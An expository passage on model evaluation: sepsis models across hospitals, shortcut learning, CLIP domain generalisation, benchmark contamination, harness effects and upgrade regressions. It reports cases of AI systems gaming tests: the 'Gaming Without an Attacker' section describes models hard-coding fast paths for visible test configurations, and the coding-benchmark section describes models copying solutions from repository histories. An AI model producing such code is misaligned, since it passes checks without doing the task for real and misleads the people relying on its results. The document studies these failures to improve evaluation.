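Even where average scores hold up, models trained at different hospitals may disagree about individual patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) used models trained at Emory and models trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, to score the same patients every hour. The median correlation between the two sets of hourly scores was 0.54 for MIMIC-IV patients and 0.59 for Emory patients, compared with at least 0.90 between models trained at the same institution. For about one patient in seven, the two sets of scores tended to move in opposite directions, so whether the patient seemed to a doctor to be getting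 worse would have depended on where the model was trained.

### Proof at many sites, or a test at each one

Researchers disagree about what hospitals and developers should do about this. Some think developers should prove that a model works at outside hospitals before releasing it widely. An editorial published with the 2021 sepsis study called for this, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that many approved devices lack external validation, so regulatory approval does not guarantee that a model has been tested at outside hospitals.

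The best argument for early testing at many sites is that it can find a bad definition or a shortcut before hundreds of hospitals install the model, many of which couldn't find the problem themselves. A hospital with 39 cases of pneumonia, as in Zech and colleagues' Indiana data, could barely distinguish an AUC of 0.75 from one of 0.88. But testing at many sites can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere, like the chest tubes described earlier. Zech and colleagues suggest that portable scanners could be another.

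The other view is that no number of outside tests can guarantee that a model will work at the next hospital. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever "fully validated", because patients and medical practice keep changing. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* calls validation a "snapshot" and asks for continued monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test models at each clinic before use and check them regularly afterwards.

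The sepsis results support this second view. If the four health systems in the 2026 study are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth system runs from about 0.71 to beyond 1. Four good results therefore don't rule out a mediocre fifth, and they don't show what threshold the fifth system should use. But a local test doesn't replace outside testing when a developer intends to sell a model widely. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests testing a model meant for one hospital mainly on that hospital's later patients, and testing a model meant for many hospitals across those hospitals.

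The same article recommends a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its predictions. The hospital can use the results to choose a threshold and estimate how many alarms its nurses will have to answer. It can also use local records to improve the model. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) found that the best approach depends on how many local records the hospital has. A hospital with very few should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should refit that model to its own records, and one with plenty gains nothing from the outside data.

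A model trained on a hospital's own data still needs to be checked for shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could use the type of scanner as a clue to pneumonia even within one hospital.

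Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alarms. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alarm more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded frequency of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new model, which is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using the old model's alarms. A silent trial before a hospital introduces its first alarm avoids this problem and provides a baseline for later monitoring.

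## Holding out a domain when the model was pretrained on the web

Developers train general-purpose language models on a large part of the web and rarely publish a full list of sources, so a bank that builds its assistant on one usually can't be certain that any public dataset is new to the model. A hospital testing a sepsis model has an easier task, because it can usually find out whether its own records were in the training data.

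During pretraining, the model may have seen the test examples themselves or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Or it may have seen only other examples from the same domain, such as other companies' customer calls. Contamination can make a score misleading for any purpose, but having seen other examples from the domain is a problem only when the score is used to support claims about unfamiliar domains.

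### Image benchmarks after large-scale pretraining

Image classifiers had this problem before anyone pretrained them on the web, because most started from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues compared retraining only the last layer of such a network with retraining all of it. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave higher average accuracy on held-out domains (67.9% against 65.5%), which suggests that most of the performance came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet's photographs, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for retraining the whole network.

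Yu and colleagues therefore recommended testing with networks pretrained without labels. Retraining the whole of one such network was better on Office-Home too, but it reached only 57.3%. The test is cleaner, but the model is much weaker than one people would use.

Many recent classifiers start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and learns to make the lists similar when the text describes the image. It can classify an image without further training by picking the class name whose list is most similar to the image's.

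Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how far CLIP's pretraining explains its results on five DomainBed datasets. They first looked up the most similar pretraining image for each test image, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how well CLIP had already matched the image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. If u is the list of numbers for the image and v the list for "a photo of a [class]", then

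alignment = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the label as written text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if their alignment was above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was below. The names are misleading because alignment doesn't show whether the pretraining data contained similar images. It can also be low because the labelled object fills little of the image.

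They trained each method on whole domains, as in DomainBed, and tested it separately on the two parts of the held-out domain. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. The last column also includes the discarded images.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
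| CLIPood, the best single method overall | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Reference model, trained on all domains | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. The reference model, which had the held-out domain in its training data, drops by 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop is probably due to harder pictures. The gap between the two models, which is 6.3 points on the well-aligned images and 18.7 on the poorly aligned ones, is a better measure of unfamiliarity than CLIPood's drop alone.

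Most of that difference comes from one dataset of wildlife photographs. On the poorly aligned photographs, CLIPood was right 19.9% of the time and the reference model 83.2%. Without that dataset, the average difference would be 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones. On Office-Home, CLIPood slightly outperformed the reference model on both kinds of image.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on what CLIP learned in pretraining and learn few general features from the training domains. The way they split the data partly produces this result, because they sorted the images by the same similarity that CLIP uses to classify them. The poorly aligned part will therefore contain many pictures that CLIP got wrong before fine-tuning, much as ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one network got wrong. The fine-tuning method still makes a difference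 on that part, where CLIPood scored 10 points higher than plain training.

The same results show how much broad pretraining has achieved. Without any training on PACS, CLIP correctly classified 97.0% of the dataset's photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Standard fine-tuning on three of the styles lowered its average accuracy on the fourth to 85.2%. Cartoons and sketches were difficult unseen domains in 2020, but they are familiar to a model trained on the web. For someone who wants to sort cartoons, it doesn't matter how the model learned about them.

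Standard benchmarks may also be too easy because their domains are too similar. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to measure how different the domains in several image benchmarks are, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less the fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. Their measure of distance combined unfamiliar images with unfamiliar class names. The correlation was only −0.10 for distance based on images alone and −0.61 for distance based on class names alone, so new categories seem to have mattered more than new kinds of picture.

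They also tried to create an unseen domain by making CLIP forget one. They trained it further on general images while pushing it to treat pictures from DomainNet like random noise. Its accuracy on DomainNet's clip art was 53.0%, compared with 67.0% for a copy that had the further training without the forgetting. But its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets was also 4.2 points lower than the copy's, so the method also hurt performance outside the target domain. Pretraining a new model without the domain would be a cleaner test, but most researchers can't afford it.

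### Contamination and faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a real bug report and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check the change. The bug reports and their solutions are public, so they are likely to end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark that included using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks and look for contamination. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds to a model's score.

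The audit also found faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so most correct solutions would fail. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

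Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass an overly strict test by using a required name that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included the software version that had introduced the required parameter. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could explain an apparent gain of that size.

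OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these more closely and classed 200 as broken, and a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken.

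The best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. OpenAI's two counts put the number of sound tasks at only 531 and 482. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Models can pass broken tasks because some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes, while others are too strict but still possible to satisfy. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower the score, and the number of broken tasks doesn't show what the correct score would be.

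Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the answers to be in the training data, so it could happen even with new tasks if the model has access to a file that contains the solution.

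### The same test in a different setting

A language model needs software around it to present the task, carry out its actions and store its notes. This software is called a harness or scaffold, and changing it can change the score even when the model and the test stay the same.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a model has to figure out how an unfamiliar game works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The puzzles were the same, so neither contamination nor faulty puzzles can explain the difference.

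According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap reflect the change of model and 37.2 reflect the change of harness. The Standard harness had also limited Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

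Which score to use depends on the claim. Anyone who wants to rank models should run them all in one harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A company that will run Astra with the adapter should care more about Astra's score with the adapter. Scaffold changes can also affect comparisons over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026, so part of any rise in its scores after that date may come from the upgrade.

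When a score suddenly jumps, evaluators can first check the harness, which is the easiest cause to test, by running the old model in the new harness. They can look for faulty tests by having people review a sample of both failures and passes. Contamination is the hardest cause to rule out, and the best check is usually whether the gain also appears on new tasks of the same kind.

### Substitutes for a held-out domain

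Since public datasets may no longer be unseen, evaluators use several kinds of replacement.

| Test material | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | How it loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material newer than the training cut-off | The exact material did not exist when the training data ended | Older material of the same kind may have been in the training data | Developers release models with later cut-offs |
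| A private test set | Outsiders can't copy it into training data while it stays private | It may resemble public data, and outsiders can't check it for faults | Leaks, and repeated tuning against its scores |
| Freshly written tasks | No published copy of the question and answer exists yet | The writers may have reworked well-known problems | It becomes public data once somebody publishes it |
| The user's own records | The test comes from the work the user needs done | There may be few records, and some may contain copied public text | The work changes, or the user adjusts the system on the same records |

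A cut-off date helps only if it covers every stage of training, including any fine-tuning after pretraining. Even then, a model with web access can look up newer material. Evaluators who test a commercial model on a private set have to send the questions through the developer's servers, so they lose sole control of them. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

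All four kinds of material reduce the risk of contamination, but none guarantees that the domain is new to the model. If the bank records 500 customer calls next month, existing models can't have trained on those calls, but they may have trained on thousands of other telephone conversations. That is good for the bank, because its future customers will also call by telephone, but it would be a problem for researchers who want to know how the model handles an unfamiliar channel. They need material that the web is unlikely to contain, and even then they can't be certain that the domain is new.

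### Programs that work only on the tests they were tuned for

A held-out test can also lose its value if its details become known. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, shows this with programs written by three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the test software kept it only if it was correct and had a better speed score than the current version on a few visible configurations, such as particular grid sizes or mathematical settings. After the search, Gallego measured the final program on a configuration held out of the search.

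Across 22 tasks, the searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. On the held-out configurations, 37 were still at least 5% faster and 16 were not. Of those 16, two gave wrong results, four ran at about the same speed as the original, and ten were slower. Eight of the ten lost only 3% to 12% in speed, but the other two ran at about a quarter and a third of the original speed.

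Gallego traced most of the failures to code that treated the visible configurations as special cases. In one task, the setting d was 2 in every visible configuration. Opus wrote a fast path for that value, which made the program 8.1 times as fast. When d was 3, the program used a slower general path and ran at 0.9 times the original speed. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the tests, and the instructions called for code that handled any setting. The search kept whatever scored best, much as selecting a model on familiar data can favour one that relies on a shortcut.

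Two of the failures occurred because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so no improvement could show. Four of the 37 successes came from tasks whose instructions named the held-out configuration by mistake, and the models had written a special case for it. If we exclude those two failures and add the four special cases, 18 of the 53 programs, or 34%, fitted the test too closely.

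Gallego then repeated the tasks with and without that information. All four special cases disappeared when the instructions no longer named the held-out configuration, and one program's held-out speed fell from 2.3 to 0.7 times the original. The overall share of programs that passed the held-out test did not change, so disclosure inflated only some of the results. He recommends holding out conditions that a programmer can't list in the code. In one task, for example, he changed how often different input values occurred. No program contained a special case for this, and the drop in performance reflected a real weakness in the program's method.

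Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, can also make a benchmark less informative. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained small open models on the training questions of a benchmark, trained copies on its test questions, and compared the two on the test. They define the gap as

(accuracy after training on the test set − accuracy after training on the training set) / accuracy after training on the test set.

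On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.0% whether or not it was trained on the test questions, up from 68.8% before the training. Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't measure further progress in generalisation. The result could also mean that the model generalises very well to new questions of the same kind. In either case, it is weak evidence of how the model would do on other kinds of question.

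To test those, they trained models on 2,000 similar problems and measured the change in accuracy on five groups of problems that were increasingly different in content. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the closest group and lost 2.5 on the furthest, while a 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 and lost 3.8. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and may be due to chance. The steady decline in the change in accuracy across the groups, which appeared in both models, is more convincing than the loss on the furthest group.

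### Losses that an upgrade's total score hides

Companies that use a commercial model through its API have to switch when the developer withdraws it, and they usually check whether the new model's benchmark scores are higher. To examine what this comparison hides, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Repeating the questions matters because a model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

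They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. To check the method, they randomly swapped answers between the two models 1,000 times. The method found no reliable changes in at least 95% of these trials.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
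|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
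| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made the model reliably worse on some questions, including in the six cases where the total score rose. These percentages don't apply to benchmarks in general, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models got many questions right only some of the time. There would be fewer changes on easier benchmarks, where the models nearly always answer correctly.

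Some of the losses depend on how strictly the software scores the answers. Sol's score for following instructions was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's under strict rules, but only 0.04 points below under rules that allow small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice a decline, but it could break a program that expects an exact format.

Losses on individual questions may also be scattered at random over many subjects, in which case no group of users will be much worse off. Xu and Wu's breakdown of the knowledge questions suggests that the total is a reasonable guide for most subjects. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, accuracy rose by 3.0 to 22.2 points in ten of the 13 disciplines, although most of these had fewer than 20 questions. It fell only in military science, which had four questions. But it rose by just 0.1 points in science, the largest discipline, with 180 questions.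 Accuracy also rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy but only 0.1 on those labelled hard. A scientific laboratory that upgraded because of the 3.8-point gain in the total might see no benefit.

Total scores are more useful for comparing models that are far apart. The near-straight lines for image classifiers and the similar rankings of Turkish speech recognisers both come from systems with a wide range of scores. The three GPT models are close together, and their order depends on the benchmark. Sol is best on knowledge, while GPT-5.5 is best on mathematics and following instructions. There is less evidence from actual work. Xu and Wu cite a test in which the company Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 five times each on 711 business workflows and found that GPT-5.6 did worse on some tasks. Two models are too few to show whether benchmark rankings predict rankings on such work.

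The bank could use public scores to narrow its choice to a few models and then test those on its own customers' requests. It should run each request many times. When Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each model, the answer changed from correct to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable losses. It also did so in 88 cases that were not reliable losses, so for half of the apparent failures, the bank's developers would have been looking for a problem that might not exist.
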